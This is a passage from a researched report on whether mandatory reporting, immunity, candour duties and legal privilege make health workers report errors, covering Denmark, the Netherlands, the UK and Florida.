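Danish hospitals came next. A study of 1,097 patient records, published in 2001, had found that 9% of patients suffered an adverse event and that 40% of these events were preventable. Parliament passed the Patient Safety Act unanimously in June 2003, and it took effect in January 2004. Lundgaard, Raboel and colleagues (2005), in *The Danish patient safety experience*, describe the original procedure:

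1. A health worker who is involved in an adverse event, or sees one, must report it. Near misses count too. At first the duty covered events involving medication or invasive procedures and other serious events, and in 2006 it expanded to all types.
2. The report goes to the region, which owns the hospital. The head of the ward usually analyses it with the ward's safety representative and the hospital's patient safety manager.
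3. The region removes everything that could identify the patient or staff and sends the report to the National Board of Health. The hospital and department remain identifiable.
4. The Board looks for patterns and tells hospitals what it has learned.

The internal and external reports are therefore versions of the same document, so Danish counts are more useful for measuring internal reporting than counts from Massachusetts, where a hospital could send more reports to the state even if its nurses wrote no more than before.

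The Act also bars employers from disciplining health workers for reporting an event, the supervisory authority from acting against them for it, and courts from punishing them for it. The bodies that handle complaints, supervision and patients' compensation have no access to the reports.

Staff filed 5,740 reports in 2004, almost twice the 3,000 or so that the Board had expected. They could report anonymously, but most gave their names, which Lundgaard and colleagues took as a sign of confidence in the system. This is weak evidence that staff as a whole trusted the system, because those who distrusted it most may not have reported at all. Lundgaard and colleagues also worked for the Danish Society for Patient Safety, which had helped design the system.

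Not all the reports resulted from the Act, either. The Copenhagen Hospital Corporation had run its own reporting system since 2002, and its staff filed 6,011 reports in three years, according to *Adverse events management methods and results of a development project*. More than half of the 92 cases the corporation investigated in depth concerned events that staff had not been obliged to report. Staff evidently saw their responsibility as extending beyond the compulsory list, contrary to what crowding-out theory would predict.

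Denmark extended the duty beyond hospitals to municipalities, pharmacies and doctors' practices in 2010, and gave patients and relatives the right to report in 2011, according to Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed, the Danish name of the same society. National totals from before and after these dates are not comparable because many more people could report afterwards.

### What the guarantee leaves open

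The hospital guarantee is narrower than the aviation one. A Danish nurse who hung lidocaine in place of heparin would have to report it, and nobody could use her report against her. But if the patient's daughter complained, the authorities could investigate the same error using the patient's chart and testimony from the nurse's colleagues, and having reported it would not protect her. An air traffic controller who reports an error, by contrast, gains immunity for the error itself. SKYbrary describes the aviation law as the only one in Denmark that grants such immunity for an otherwise punishable act.

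In the Svendborg case, a hospital doctor said in 2013 that they had told staff to measure a diabetic patient's blood sugar, but the doctor had not written the instruction down. Nobody measured it in time, and the patient developed dangerously low blood sugar and later died. Prosecutors charged the doctor with gross negligence. A high court convicted the doctor in 2017 and imposed a small fine, but the Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2018.

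Thousands of Danish doctors protested under the slogan "it could have been me". Many signed a declaration of no confidence in the Patient Safety Authority, which supervises health workers. The prosecution took place outside the reporting system, so the state had kept its promise about reports. But the Act had never protected doctors from prosecution over an error, so keeping that promise would not reassure a doctor who feared ending up in court.

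The doctors' distrust mattered for reporting because the Patient Safety Authority had also run the national reporting database since 2015. Reports reached the authority without names, and formal barriers separated its two functions. Staff could still doubt that it used their reports only for learning, as Dansk Selskab for Patientsikkerhed's *Høringssvar om UTH i sundhedsvæsenet* (2024) argued. The society had warned of this when the authority was new. Reason's advice to separate those who collect reports from those who can punish applies to what staff believe as well as to what the law allows.

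### Did hospitals learn anything?

Some reports led to changes in Copenhagen's hospitals. After 12 reports of surgery on the wrong site or the wrong patient, including five errors caught before the first incision, the hospitals adopted a checking procedure in all surgical departments. After 56 reports and an in-depth investigation, they arranged for each department to use only one type of infusion pump.

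The national results were poorer. In the system's early days, the Board offered little beyond quarterly newsletters and a few alerts. Lundgaard and colleagues thought the system's greatest weakness was that nobody had specified what the national level had to produce. Jensen, Christensen and colleagues (2010) reviewed the literature and interviewed key people for *Patient safety in a health technology assessment perspective*. They found no evidence that the Act had improved patient safety, despite the substantial resources spent on reporting. The Act may still have reduced errors, since a fall would have been hard to detect without regular chart reviews.

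Underreporting also remained severe. *Learning and feedback Danish patient safety incident reporting system can be improved* cites an estimate that only 4% of incidents reached the national database. It lists busyness, fatigue and awkward forms among the reasons for not reporting, and a promise of immunity can't remove any of these. The study itself found shortcomings in feedback and signs that people handling incidents still focused on individuals.

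### Too many reports, or too much paperwork?

The society that had campaigned for the system became one of its main critics. In 2016 it proposed giving better feedback to people who reported incidents and handling most incidents locally, because very few needed a national authority's attention. It later complained that changes since 2015 had increased documentation for staff and made the classification of incidents less clear.

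Officials accepted some of this. They tested a shorter form and a revised duty in 100 clinical units from March 2020, according to a minister's answer to Folketinget. In July 2023 they narrowed the duty. Health workers must now report events that caused, or could have caused, death or serious harm. They must report other events only if they judge that reporting them could help improve safety, according to sundhed.dk's *Lovgrundlag for utilsigtede hændelser*.

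The change should leave safety staff more time for the reports that matter. It also lets the nurse make some of the decisions previously made by whoever classified her report. She may decide that a minor mistake is not worth reporting, although she cannot know whether other wards have made the same one. A fall in reports after July 2023 would therefore not be evidence that staff had become more afraid.

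In 2024 the government proposed abolishing both the guarantee and the national database. The society's board, which included hospital owners, doctors, nurses and patients, called the proposal completely unacceptable. It predicted that staff would gradually become less open, and pointed out that Norway had abolished its national overview of serious events in 2019, regretted it and was now bringing it back. The board had an interest in the outcome, since it suggested the society could help run a replacement. But even the hospital owners, who have to pay for the paperwork, wanted to keep the guarantee.

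Danish Regions was to take over the reports and the database from the supervisor on 1 May 2025, under rules that otherwise largely continued those of 2023, according to Indenrigs- og Sundhedsministeriet, the interior and health ministry. Danish Regions is the association of the regional authorities that own the hospitals. The new arrangement isn't entirely neutral either, because the regions employ many of the people who report.

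### The Dutch alternative

Dutch hospitals must report any unexpected event that kills or seriously harms a patient because of a problem with the quality of care. The hospital does its own investigation and has eight weeks to send the findings to the national inspectorate. Inspectors score the investigation on 25 points, such as whether the investigators asked "why" often enough and sought the family's views. The inspectorate both collects the reports and regulates the hospitals, the arrangement that Danish critics wanted to end.

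De Kam, Kok and colleagues (2020), in *How incident reporting systems can stimulate social and participative learning*, found that reporting by Dutch hospitals still rose, from 515 events in 2009 to 1,060 in 2018. Reports peaked at 1,306 in 2016, after heavy media coverage of unreported events at a hospital in Utrecht, but inspectors judged that many of that year's reports did not qualify. One inspector said that a hospital without serious events used to look like the best one, whereas now "something's not right". Managers have a reason to ask for reports when the regulator is suspicious of hospitals that submit none.

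The researchers also analysed the scores of 4,667 investigations from mid-2013 to early 2019. The average score rose from 59% to 89% at the 20 hospitals that scored lowest in the first year, and from 80% to 90% at the 20 that scored highest. Some of the lowest group's gain would probably have happened anyway, because hospitals with an unusually bad year tend to do better afterwards. The hospitals may also have learned to write what inspectors wanted. One investigator said that if the inspectorate asked for the number of hours spent, the hospital would add it to the checklist, because "We want to score 100%."

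Investigators often paid little attention when the staff involved disagreed with their recommendations, and some recommendations were lost when a manager left. Investigating serious events also took time away from minor ones, from which the hospital might have learned more. Paperwork was again a problem, although here the burden fell mostly on investigators. The Dutch figures cover what hospitals told the inspectorate, so they don't show whether nurses reported more near misses to their own managers.

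### Was it the duty or the guarantee?

Denmark made reporting compulsory and free of sanctions at the same time, so comparing the number of reports before and after cannot separate the two effects. The best clue is that controllers reported only 15 losses of separation in a year before 2001, although the notes to the aviation bill say their terms of service already obliged them to tell accident investigators about accidents and incidents. Many such losses were probably too minor for the old duty to cover. But if some of the unreported ones were serious enough, a duty without protection from sanctions had failed to get them reported.

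The pilots' reports also suggest that protection matters. Many of these reports were voluntary, and the number kept falling after journalists showed that they could obtain them. The pilots' legal duties had not changed, but they apparently had less confidence that their reports would stay secret. Immunity from fines would not have solved this problem, so the authority insisted on confidentiality as well as immunity.

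The duty to report probably contributed as well. Controllers could tell colleagues who thought reporting disloyal that it was compulsory, and immunity covered only events that they were required to report. Staying silent was also risky if someone else had seen the mistake. American airline programmes, which protect people who report voluntarily, are a better test of what protection can achieve without a duty to report.

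Compulsory reporting and immunity also tend to go together for a legal reason. The European Convention on Human Rights limits a state's power to force people to disclose their own offences and then punish them for what they disclosed. According to the notes to the bill, immunity avoids this difficulty. A European legislature that wants to compel people to report their own punishable mistakes may therefore have to offer them some protection, even if it does not expect this to increase reporting.

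The hospital evidence supports both explanations less well. Reports exceeded expectations in the first year, so compulsion did not silence Danish staff, but most incidents still went unreported despite the duty to report and the guarantee against sanctions. Researchers could use the 2025 transfer of the database to learn how much it matters who receives the reports, because the duty and the guarantee stayed largely the same. They would need to compare reports with chart reviews from before and after the transfer, and allow for any delayed effects of the narrower duty introduced in 2023.

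## Has the UK's duty of candour made health staff more open?

England's best-known duty of openness concerns what a hospital tells the patient, whereas Denmark's laws concern what health workers tell a national database. Since 2014, when an unexpected event in an English hospital's care harms a patient, the hospital has had to tell them, apologise and explain what it knows. A regulator enforces this statutory duty of candour but does not receive the disclosure. The duty is still relevant to internal reporting, because a hospital cannot explain an error to a family if its staff have not reported it.

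### What happened to staff who spoke up at Stafford

The duty grew out of a scandal at Stafford Hospital, run by the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust, where many patients suffered serious neglect between 2005 and 2009. The barrister Robert Francis led a public inquiry, which reported in February 2013. Helene Donnelly, a nurse in the emergency department, was one of the witnesses. She had complained that senior nurses expected colleagues to falsify waiting times. After she complained, colleagues threatened her, and she became afraid to walk to her car alone after a shift.

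Francis blamed the trust's board above all. He wrote that it "did not listen sufficiently to its patients and staff", in a passage that Baroness Brinton read to the House of Lords (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Prisoners Bill Debate*, 2024). Some staff had been candid. After the hospital sent home a young man with a ruptured spleen and he died, a consultant wrote an internal report criticising the patient's care, but the trust kept it from the coroner. Francis concluded that the health service had an "institutional instinct" to prefer concealment under pressure.

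He proposed a law with three parts. Hospitals would have to tell patients when treatment might have caused death or serious injury. Doctors, nurses and other registered professionals would have to tell their employer when they suspected such harm. Any professional or director who knowingly obstructed these disclosures, or misled a patient or regulator, would commit a crime.

The second part would have been a personal duty to make internal reports, much like Pennsylvania's, but the government enacted only the first part. Don Berwick, an American patient safety expert who reviewed the options for ministers in 2013, had warned that fear damages safety and that an automatic duty to tell patients about every error and near miss would lead to defensive record-keeping. Ministers left professional regulators to enforce honesty among individuals. According to Kennedys' *The duty of candour*, these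 regulators bring proceedings against clinicians who are not open with patients. A nurse in England can therefore lose her licence for a lack of candour, though she cannot be imprisoned for it.

### What a hospital has to tell the patient

The duty is set out in Regulation 20 of a set of 2014 regulations. It is enforced by the Care Quality Commission (CQC), which regulates health and social care in England. Under CQC's *Regulation 20* (2022), an event is a "notifiable safety incident" if it meets three conditions: it was unintended or unexpected, it happened during care that the CQC regulates, and a health professional reasonably believes that it has caused, or could still cause, death or at least moderate harm. In an NHS hospital, moderate harm means significant but temporary harm that needs a moderate increase in treatment, such as extra time in hospital. Prolonged psychological harm also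 meets the third condition.

An incident can be notifiable even if nobody was at fault. If a dentist's latex gloves cause a severe reaction in a child with an unknown allergy, the incident is notifiable. If a heart operation goes to plan but the patient has a stroke and dies, it is not, because nothing unexpected happened in the care. Near misses are also outside the definition. A hospital that hung lidocaine instead of heparin would have to follow the procedure if the patient needed extra days in hospital and suffered significant harm, but not if a nurse changed the bag in time. It would still have a general duty to be open about the mistake, but the law firm Browne Jacobson points out that this duty carries no statutory penalty.

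As soon as reasonably practicable after learning of a notifiable incident, the hospital must speak to the patient in person, or to a representative if the patient has died or cannot make decisions. It must give a true account of everything it knows so far, say what further enquiries it will make, and apologise, which is not an admission of liability. It must then repeat this in writing, later send the results of its enquiries, and keep a record.

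Providers may also have to report the same incident to a national NHS system or to the CQC, depending on the type of provider and the harm. Separate rules govern these reports, so telling the family does not meet this requirement. National reporting in England began in 2003 as a voluntary scheme, so its incident counts do not measure compliance with the duty of candour.

Whether the duty applies depends on how the hospital classifies the incident. A clinician who calls a torn organ a known complication may spare the hospital a difficult conversation with the family. To address this, Scotland's duty, in force since April 2018, requires the opinion of a health professional who was not involved in the incident. Organisations must also publish annual reports on their use of the procedure. Wales introduced a duty for NHS bodies in April 2023, with a lower threshold that covers anything more than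 minimal harm. It also requires annual reports. Neither country attached a specific criminal penalty. Northern Ireland had no statutory duty of candour during these years.

### How often has anyone paid for silence?

In England, a provider commits an offence under the duty only by failing to notify the patient properly, and the maximum fine is £2,500 for each offence. Instead of prosecuting, the CQC can issue a fixed penalty notice of £1,250. It can also impose conditions on a provider or cancel its registration, as it can for all kinds of failings.

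The CQC brought no prosecutions under the duty until September 2020, and five succeeded between then and the end of 2024, according to a minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Health Services* (2024). The fines for the candour offences totalled £10,700. Two care companies also paid separate fines of £120,000 and £24,000 for unsafe care.

Official figures on penalty notices are unreliable. A minister's table for 2014 to 2023, also published by Parallel Parliament, shows four notices in total and none in 2019. But the CQC announced 13 notices against a single trust in October 2019 (*Trust fined for failures in complying with Duty of Candour regulation*, 2019), and Landmark Chambers describes another against a Bradford trust in January 2019. The law firm HCR Law counted 17. Even 17 is very few for a health service with hundreds of millions of patient contacts a year.

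The first prosecution under the duty concerned Elsie Woodfield, aged 91, who died at Derriford Hospital in Plymouth in December 2017 after an endoscopy tore her oesophagus. The trust did not explain openly to her family what had happened or apologise in good time. It was ordered to pay £12,565, which included a £1,600 fine but was mostly legal costs, according to CQC's *Care Quality Commission prosecutes University Hospitals Plymouth NHS Trust* (2020). The trust had wrongly treated the injury as a complication and so did not follow its candour policy, according to Mills & Reeve's *CQC's prosecution for duty of candour breach "sends a clear message"* (2021).

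The 13 notices went to Royal Cornwall Hospitals, which paid £16,250. In a routine 2017 review of the trust's serious incident investigations, CQC inspectors found seven incidents, including drug errors and delayed diagnoses, in which the trust had failed to tell patients or families promptly.

In Cornwall, somebody had evidently reported or noticed the incidents, because the trust had investigated them, but managers failed to tell the families. This fits what Francis found about the dead man's internal report, so the best-documented breaches of the duty provide very little evidence about whether nurses speak up. The duty also gives hospitals an incentive to record less. Inspectors look for breaches by reading a hospital's incident files, including incidents that the hospital did not mark as notifiable, so thorough records make breaches easier to find. With fines this low the incentive is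 probably weak, but it would be stronger if Parliament raised them.

### What staff say about openness

In the annual NHS Staff Survey of hundreds of thousands of workers in England, the share who said that their organisation treats people involved in errors and near misses fairly rose from about 52% in 2015 to about 60% in 2019. The duty of candour may have contributed to this rise, but the survey results can't isolate its effect. Every English trust was subject to the duty, so there is no comparison group, and the health service also appointed "Freedom to Speak Up" guardians, whom staff can approach with concerns, during the same period.

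The share of staff who said they would feel secure raising concerns about unsafe clinical practice later fell, from about 75% in 2021 to about 71% in 2023. Fewer than 60% were confident that their organisation would act on a concern. The pandemic and staff shortages could explain the decline as easily as anything to do with candour.

The survey's evidence is weakest on reporting. In the mid-2010s, around nine in ten staff who had recently seen an error or near miss said that they or a colleague had reported it. This looks implausibly high beside the Australian audit, in which reports covered about 1% of serious prescribing errors. The two figures could both be right, because staff can only answer for errors they recognised, but people are also likely to overstate how reliably they report.

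Graham Martin and colleagues evaluated England's openness policies as a whole in *Encouraging openness in health care* (2023), using staff and patient surveys, interviews, a survey of board members and case studies. They found mixed progress, which depended on whether an organisation made openness part of its everyday work and had working administrative systems. Memories of earlier failed efforts also held some organisations back. Because they studied the policies together, their results cannot isolate the effect of Regulation 20.

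Blame had not disappeared. *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From* (Louch, Macrae and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of the English health service published since 2015. The largest staff survey covered 581 clinicians at 11 trusts. Their reasons for not reporting incidents were that they lacked time, expected no action and heard nothing back. Many also thought that fear of repercussions contributed to a poor reporting culture. In another survey, of 267 staff at five hospitals, a third had never reported an adverse incident, and only 28% of those who had reported one received feedback.

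Staff at a large mental health trust named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to reporting incidents, but many also believed that the main purpose of reports was to find out who was to blame. Difficulties in working with the police and prosecutors, a problem that rarely comes up in general hospitals, had also made them less inclined to report.

The most hopeful account came from interviews with 44 people at three ambulance trusts. Participants remembered when front-line crews expected punishment for reporting, and said that blame had since eased and most staff felt supported. This is evidence that a reporting culture can improve while a duty of candour is in force. But participants included executives and managers as well as crews, and they were describing the past from memory. None of the 19 studies compares staff before and after the duty was introduced, so they cannot show whether it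 helped.

### The government's own enquiry

The Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC) asked the public about the duty in April and May 2024. DHSC's *Findings of the call for evidence on the statutory duty of candour* (2024) reports 261 responses, nearly all to the main survey. Only 23% of respondents thought that providers complied correctly when a notifiable incident occurred. Opinions split sharply by experience:

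| Respondents | Agree that providers comply correctly | Agree that providers classify incidents correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Health or care professionals | 39% | 31% |
| Organisations | 31% | 30% |
| Patients or service users | 4% | 3% |
| Family members | 0% | 7% |

People with a grievance are more likely to answer such a call, and only 31 respondents were family members, so these percentages do not represent the health service as a whole. The professionals' answers are more informative because professionals had less reason to be harsh, and even they more often disagreed than agreed that hospitals classified incidents correctly.

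Their comments explain part of the problem. The duty and the national reporting system defined harm differently, and clinicians disagreed about what "moderate harm" meant. Some respondents thought the duty had become a formality, with template letters replacing real apologies. One professional said colleagues felt they were "declaring their own guilt" by completing the candour process, and passed the task around until they missed the deadline. Others said that staff had tried to be open but senior managers had not supported them.

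That comment about guilt is the clearest English evidence that staff can feel personally threatened by a duty placed on their organisation. The CQC does not judge individual professionals' performance, so in law the nurse is not at risk from it. But she may have to face the family in person, and her account will be in a written record. Many respondents also did not realise that the organisation's duty was separate from the professional's own, so reassuring staff about one may not help much if they are thinking of the other.

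Baroness Thornton took a more favourable view in the House of Lords in 2024, saying that the duty had become part of the culture of the NHS (Parallel Parliament). However, over half of the respondents to the call for evidence did not think that staff knew and understood what it required.

### Should concealment be a crime?

Northern Ireland has had the most direct argument about personal liability. An inquiry led by the judge John O'Hara investigated the deaths of five children in hospital. Most of the deaths were connected with hyponatraemia, a dangerous shortage of sodium in the blood that badly managed intravenous fluids can cause. In January 2018 O'Hara reported that some doctors had withheld the truth from parents and the coroner. He recommended that every health organisation and everyone who works for one have a duty of candour, and that breaking it or obstructing someone trying to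 comply be a crime. Bereaved families supported the proposal, but doctors' representatives warned of a climate of fear. Seven years later, Northern Ireland had not enacted it.

The argument has since moved to Parliament, where the government introduced the Public Office (Accountability) Bill on 16 September 2025, according to Somers-Joce (2025), in *A New Chapter for Governmental Candour?*. The bill is known as the Hillsborough Law, after the 1989 football stadium disaster that led to the deaths of 97 Liverpool supporters. The police covered up their own mistakes and blamed the crowd. The bill stalled over how it should apply to the intelligence services, but the House of Commons approved it unanimously on 14 July 2026. Lawless (2026), in *British lawmakers approve Hillsborough Law to stop official cover-ups after tragedies*, wrote that it would become law within weeks, after approval by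 the House of Lords. On 26 November it was still in the Lords, according to UK Parliament's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill*.

The Ministry of Justice's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2026) set out a duty that public authorities and officials would owe to public inquiries and coroners' investigations. If they have grounds to believe that their acts or information are relevant, they would have to notify the person in charge, unless that person has waived the requirement. When directed to, they would then have to provide information, point out what is important and correct any errors. Someone who fails to comply in order to impede the inquiry or investigation could go to prison for up to two years. Recklessness would be enough for failing to follow a direction. The bill would not replace Regulation 20 or require a nurse to report an error on her ward.

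Public inquiries are rare, but coroners investigate every death they suspect was unnatural, including many in hospital. Suppose the patient with the lidocaine had died and the nurse had told nobody about the wrong bag. Under the bill, she would have to come forward once she learned of the coroner's investigation, and she would commit a crime if she stayed silent in order to obstruct it. A nurse who foresees this has a reason to file an internal report that night, before staying silent could be a crime, but she also has a reason to fear that the report will become evidence against her.

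Denmark dealt with that fear in aviation by giving people immunity for what they disclosed. The British bill instead keeps existing exemptions for privileged information, and the law firm Bevan Brittan warns that health providers will have to think carefully about how the duty fits with the privilege against self-incrimination. The nurse may be able to withhold what the coroner most needs if the privilege protects her, but if it doesn't, the duty could force her to give evidence against herself.

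The bill would also create two offences of misconduct in public office. One, breaching a duty to prevent death or serious injury, would carry a maximum sentence of 14 years. Capsticks thinks the offences could lead to criminal investigations of matters that the health service now settles as compensation claims. The Ministry of Justice replies that they reproduce the scope of an existing common-law offence and target only the most serious wrongdoing. The bill's penalties for hiding errors would give staff a reason to disclose them, but staff would also have a reason to hide a failure that is itself an offence.

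Supporters of penalties can point to Stafford, Hillsborough and the English record since 2014. In a debate on the proposed law, the Liverpool MP Ian Byrne argued that the state had historically acted to protect its own interests, according to Parallel Parliament's *Duty of Candour for Public Authorities and Legal Representation for Bereaved Families* (2025). A £1,600 penalty is unlikely to stop a trust from doing the same. Just over half of the respondents to the 2024 call for evidence thought that the CQC had enforced the duty inadequately, and some wanted senior managers to face prosecution.

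Opponents also have evidence, though most of it concerns fear rather than behaviour. The conviction of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, who was prosecuted over a patient's care and not for concealing anything, made many doctors warier of writing down their mistakes. Staff under threat of prosecution may consult a lawyer before they write a report, so the safety team would receive it later and in less detail. Nobody has yet tested a personal criminal duty of candour on British health staff, so the size of this effect is unknown.

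The case for liability is stronger for managers than for nurses, because in Stafford and Cornwall front-line staff had already supplied much of the information and people above them had failed to pass it on. In May 2024 the Infected Blood Inquiry, which examined how the health service gave thousands of patients contaminated blood, recommended that the duty of candour cover NHS leaders personally and make them accountable for responding to safety concerns. Such a rule would put leaders who suppress reports at risk, but not the staff who write them.

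Ministers plan to extend the bill's duty beyond leaders to investigations of serious healthcare incidents and to major maternity reviews, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Public Office (Accountability) Bill (Remaining Stages)*. That would make the threat of prosecution much more immediate for nurses and doctors on wards, whose willingness to talk investigators currently rely on.

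## Do staff report more when internal safety records are kept out of court?

Prosecutions over medical errors are rare in the United States, but patients often sue. Before trial, their lawyers can usually demand relevant documents from the hospital, and a report in which a nurse describes her mistake could help them win. A privilege is a legal rule that stops people from demanding a document or using it in court. Hospitals argue that without one, staff will write less down. Patients' advocates reply that hospitals use privileges to hide evidence that injured people need. In November 2004 Florida's voters gave patients a right to see hospitals' records of adverse incidents, but in 2005 Congress created a national privilege that can cover many of the same records.

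### What the 2005 Act protects

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act set up a voluntary scheme in which hospitals can join a patient safety organisation (PSO), an outside body that collects reports from its members, looks for patterns and sends back advice. The Act protects the material a hospital prepares for the PSO, called "patient safety work product". Patients cannot obtain this material for a lawsuit, and a licensing board cannot demand it for a disciplinary case.

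HHS's *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), guidance from the federal health department, describes three ways in which a document can gain this protection:

- The hospital prepares it for a PSO and sends it there. Protection begins before that, once the hospital documents that it has collected the information in its "patient safety evaluation system", which in practice is often a secure database.
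- The PSO produces it.
- It reveals the hospital's deliberations or analysis within that system, or the fact that the hospital reported something.

Two identical documents can therefore have different legal statuses, depending on why the hospital collected them. The Act may protect witnesses' written statements if the hospital collects them only so that a PSO can look for causes, but it does not protect statements collected to prepare for a lawsuit. It never protects patients' charts or other original records, and witnesses can still testify about what they saw.

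The Act also lets a judge release protected material in a criminal case, after reading it privately and finding that it contains important evidence of a crime and is not reasonably available elsewhere. A nurse who fears prosecution therefore gains less from the Act than one who fears a lawsuit.

### How an incident report gains and loses protection

The Act does not protect records that a hospital must keep or submit under another law. HHS explains that Congress wanted hospitals to create additional information voluntarily, not to hide information they already had to give regulators. A duty to report to a regulator can therefore expose an internal report to a court, even if the regulator never acts on the report.

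Suppose that the hospital where the nurse found the lidocaine bag belonged to a PSO. Her report could go through these steps:

1. She files it in the hospital's safety database. The hospital intends to send it to the PSO, so the privilege applies at once.
2. The risk manager works out whether any law requires the hospital to record or report the error. If none does, the hospital sends the report to the PSO and can no longer withdraw it from protection.
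3. If the error seriously disabled the patient, the hospital has to notify the state. It can take the nurse's report out of the database before sending it to the PSO, note the date, and use it for the state. The report then loses its federal protection.
4. The hospital can instead leave her report where it is and fill in a separate form for the state, using the chart and interviews. The Act protects her report but not the form.
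5. If a regulator asks for the information only after the report has gone to the PSO, the hospital generally cannot hand the report over. It can do a fresh analysis from unprotected records, let staff describe what they know, or ask every provider whom the report identifies for permission.

The nurse makes none of these decisions, and she writes her report before anyone else has made them.

HHS also described two ways some hospitals seemed to be abusing the system. Some kept legally required records only in the protected database and then refused to disclose them. Others put a copy there, destroyed the original and claimed the copy was privileged. HHS responded that a copy loses its protection if the hospital no longer has the original it was required to keep, and acknowledged that this partly reversed its earlier view. Medical Economics reported that health provider groups disagreed about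 how to interpret the guidance.

The broader an external duty is, the more internal records it can expose. HHS OIG found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 (16%) of 94 harm events they had captured. At that rate, the privilege could still cover reports about most known harm. But a duty to keep records can be much broader than a duty to submit them. Medicare requires hospitals to track adverse events, and Kentucky requires them to maintain incident investigation reports. If every record that helped meet such a rule lost its protection, the privilege would cover little.

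### Florida opens the files

Florida voters passed Amendment 7, which gives patients access to "any records made or received in the course of business" about an adverse medical incident, including near misses. Hospitals must conceal the identities of the patients involved, but the amendment doesn't require them to conceal the identities of staff.

The appeal judge Nordby (2022) explained in *Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc. v. Wiles* that Florida law already required hospital staff to report adverse incidents to the risk manager within three business days, and hospitals to report the most serious ones to the state within 15 days. A Florida nurse could therefore be legally required to write a report that a patient's lawyer had a constitutional right to read. Denmark also requires health workers to report, but it keeps the reports from the bodies that handle complaints and compensation.

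In 2005 the state legislature passed a law to implement the amendment, but the law removed much of the access the amendment had granted. Patients could see only final reports from hospitals that had treated them, about conditions similar to their own, and only if the records dated from after the vote. They could not use the records in a lawsuit.

*Florida Hospital Waterman, Inc. v. Buster* (2008) concerned two malpractice suits in which hospitals had refused to hand over records. The Florida Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the amendment took effect without further legislation. It ruled four to three that the amendment covered records created before voters approved it. The court also struck down the limits the legislature had placed on the amendment.

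Justice Wells, dissenting, thought it unfair to open the older records, because doctors and others had spoken to hospital reviewers under a promise of confidentiality that had stood for more than twenty years. The majority answered that the promise had always been weaker than it looked, because state officials could inspect the records, federal courts did not honour the protection in federal cases, and courts could make the same people testify about what they had seen. The majority may have been right about the law, but Wells's point matters more for reporting. A nurse who learns that voters can cancel a promise after her colleagues have relied on it has reason to trust the next one less.

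### Can a hospital choose what is secret?

Hospitals then turned to the federal Act. Marie Charles suffered a severe neurological injury, and her brother sued Southern Baptist Hospital in Jacksonville. He asked for its records of adverse incidents, including those about other patients, starting from three years before her treatment. The hospital gave him its compulsory reports to the state and two internal reports about Ms Charles. It withheld other internal "occurrence reports", which it had placed in its patient safety evaluation system but had not sent to its PSO. The two sides disputed whether placing the reports in that system made them privileged.

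Pariente (2017), writing for the majority of the Florida Supreme Court in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida, Inc.*, concluded that the federal privilege did not cover these incident reports, because state law required hospitals to create and keep them and Amendment 7 gave patients a right to see them. Otherwise, she argued, hospitals could control what patients used in court by choosing where to store it. After this ruling, Florida hospitals could no longer withhold a legally required incident report on the grounds that it was in the protected system, even if it concerned someone other than the person suing.

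In 2017, Southern Baptist Hospital of Florida asked the US Supreme Court whether a state could override Congress's definition in this way, but the court declined to hear the case, according to Baker Donelson's *Peer Review Not Protected*. Later that month, the Florida court went further by allowing access to outside reviewers' reports and facts gathered by a hospital's lawyers, in a case about a surgeon who had clipped a patient's bile duct, according to Daily Business Review's *Amendment 7 Broadens Again* (2018).

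Since then, other courts have given hospitals more protection. An employee of Tallahassee Memorial wrote a safety report twelve days after the birth of a boy who had needed resuscitation. Doctors later diagnosed cerebral palsy, and his parents sued. In 2022 an appeal court ruled by two to one that the report was privileged and that federal law overrode Amendment 7. Unlike the reports in the Charles case, this one had gone to a PSO, and the event did not meet the state's definition of an adverse incident, which is narrower than the amendment's. Nordby noted that nobody had diagnosed a brain or spinal injury when the employee wrote the report, so it might not have been protected if the diagnosis had come earlier. The parents took the case to the Florida Supreme Court but settled before it ruled, according to the American Association for Justice's *Wiles v. Tallahassee Memorial Healthcare, Inc*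 (2023).

The same appeal court soon extended the privilege to a report on a visitor's fall, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Hospital's Slip & Fall Report Protected From Discovery* (2023).

A federal appeals court also sided with a Florida hospital group, BayCare. A doctor whom BayCare had dismissed after surgical errors wanted its files on colleagues who had made errors and kept their jobs. A lower court had ordered BayCare to produce the files because BayCare used them for more than reporting to a PSO. Brasher (2024), in *In re BayCare Medical Group*, found that the Act does not require reporting to be the files' "sole purpose". The 2016 guidance had suggested that it does, but he noted that guidance is not law and that this part contradicted the department's own rules. The lower court then reconsidered and found the files privileged, according to Bloomberg Law's *Florida Doctor Denied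 Access to Hospital's Patient Safety Data* (2024).

BayCare was well prepared for such a dispute because it wrote its reports to the state on the state's website and kept its copies outside the safety database. In 2016, the Kentucky Supreme Court had ruled that information a hospital needs to meet a state duty is not privileged, but that judges have no reason to look inside the protected system if the hospital meets the duty with separate documents, as BayCare did.

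Hospitals can therefore often keep the privilege by maintaining two sets of records. This takes staff time, and a hospital without a large legal department may get it wrong. In Florida, the Charles ruling still stands alongside the later ones, so a nurse can hardly predict whether a patient will be able to read her report. That may depend on the eventual diagnosis and on whether the hospital sends the report to a PSO.

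### Does the fear of lawsuits keep staff quiet?

Hospitals, doctors and PSOs have argued in these cases that disclosure in court discourages staff from reporting. Parks warned in *Court rules patient-safety info subject to litigation discovery*, an article for the American Medical Association, that disclosure can stifle the sharing of incident reports. In the Tallahassee case, Judge Thomas wrote that no health worker would report candidly if a court could force disclosure. He quoted a Senate report and cited a brief from the Joint Commission, but the passages he used describe this fear and contain no counts of reports.

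The American Association for Justice, which represents trial lawyers, argued that secrecy could deprive the boy's family of crucial evidence. Its members earn money from such lawsuits, but the concern is valid because a family may have no other way to learn of similar earlier errors. Supporters of Amendment 7 also wanted patients to be able to check a hospital's record before choosing it. The amendment's breadth is harder to defend. Thomas pointed out that Florida courts do not let hospitals object that a request is irrelevant to the lawsuit or too burdensome, and he argued that nobody had told voters this.

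The advocates fairly point out that the silencing effect is asserted more often than shown. Available figures suggest it is at most one of several causes of underreporting. Nuckols noted that hospital systems capture fewer than 10% of adverse events and errors, but a privilege addresses only one of the reasons she gives. It does not save staff time or clarify what they should report.

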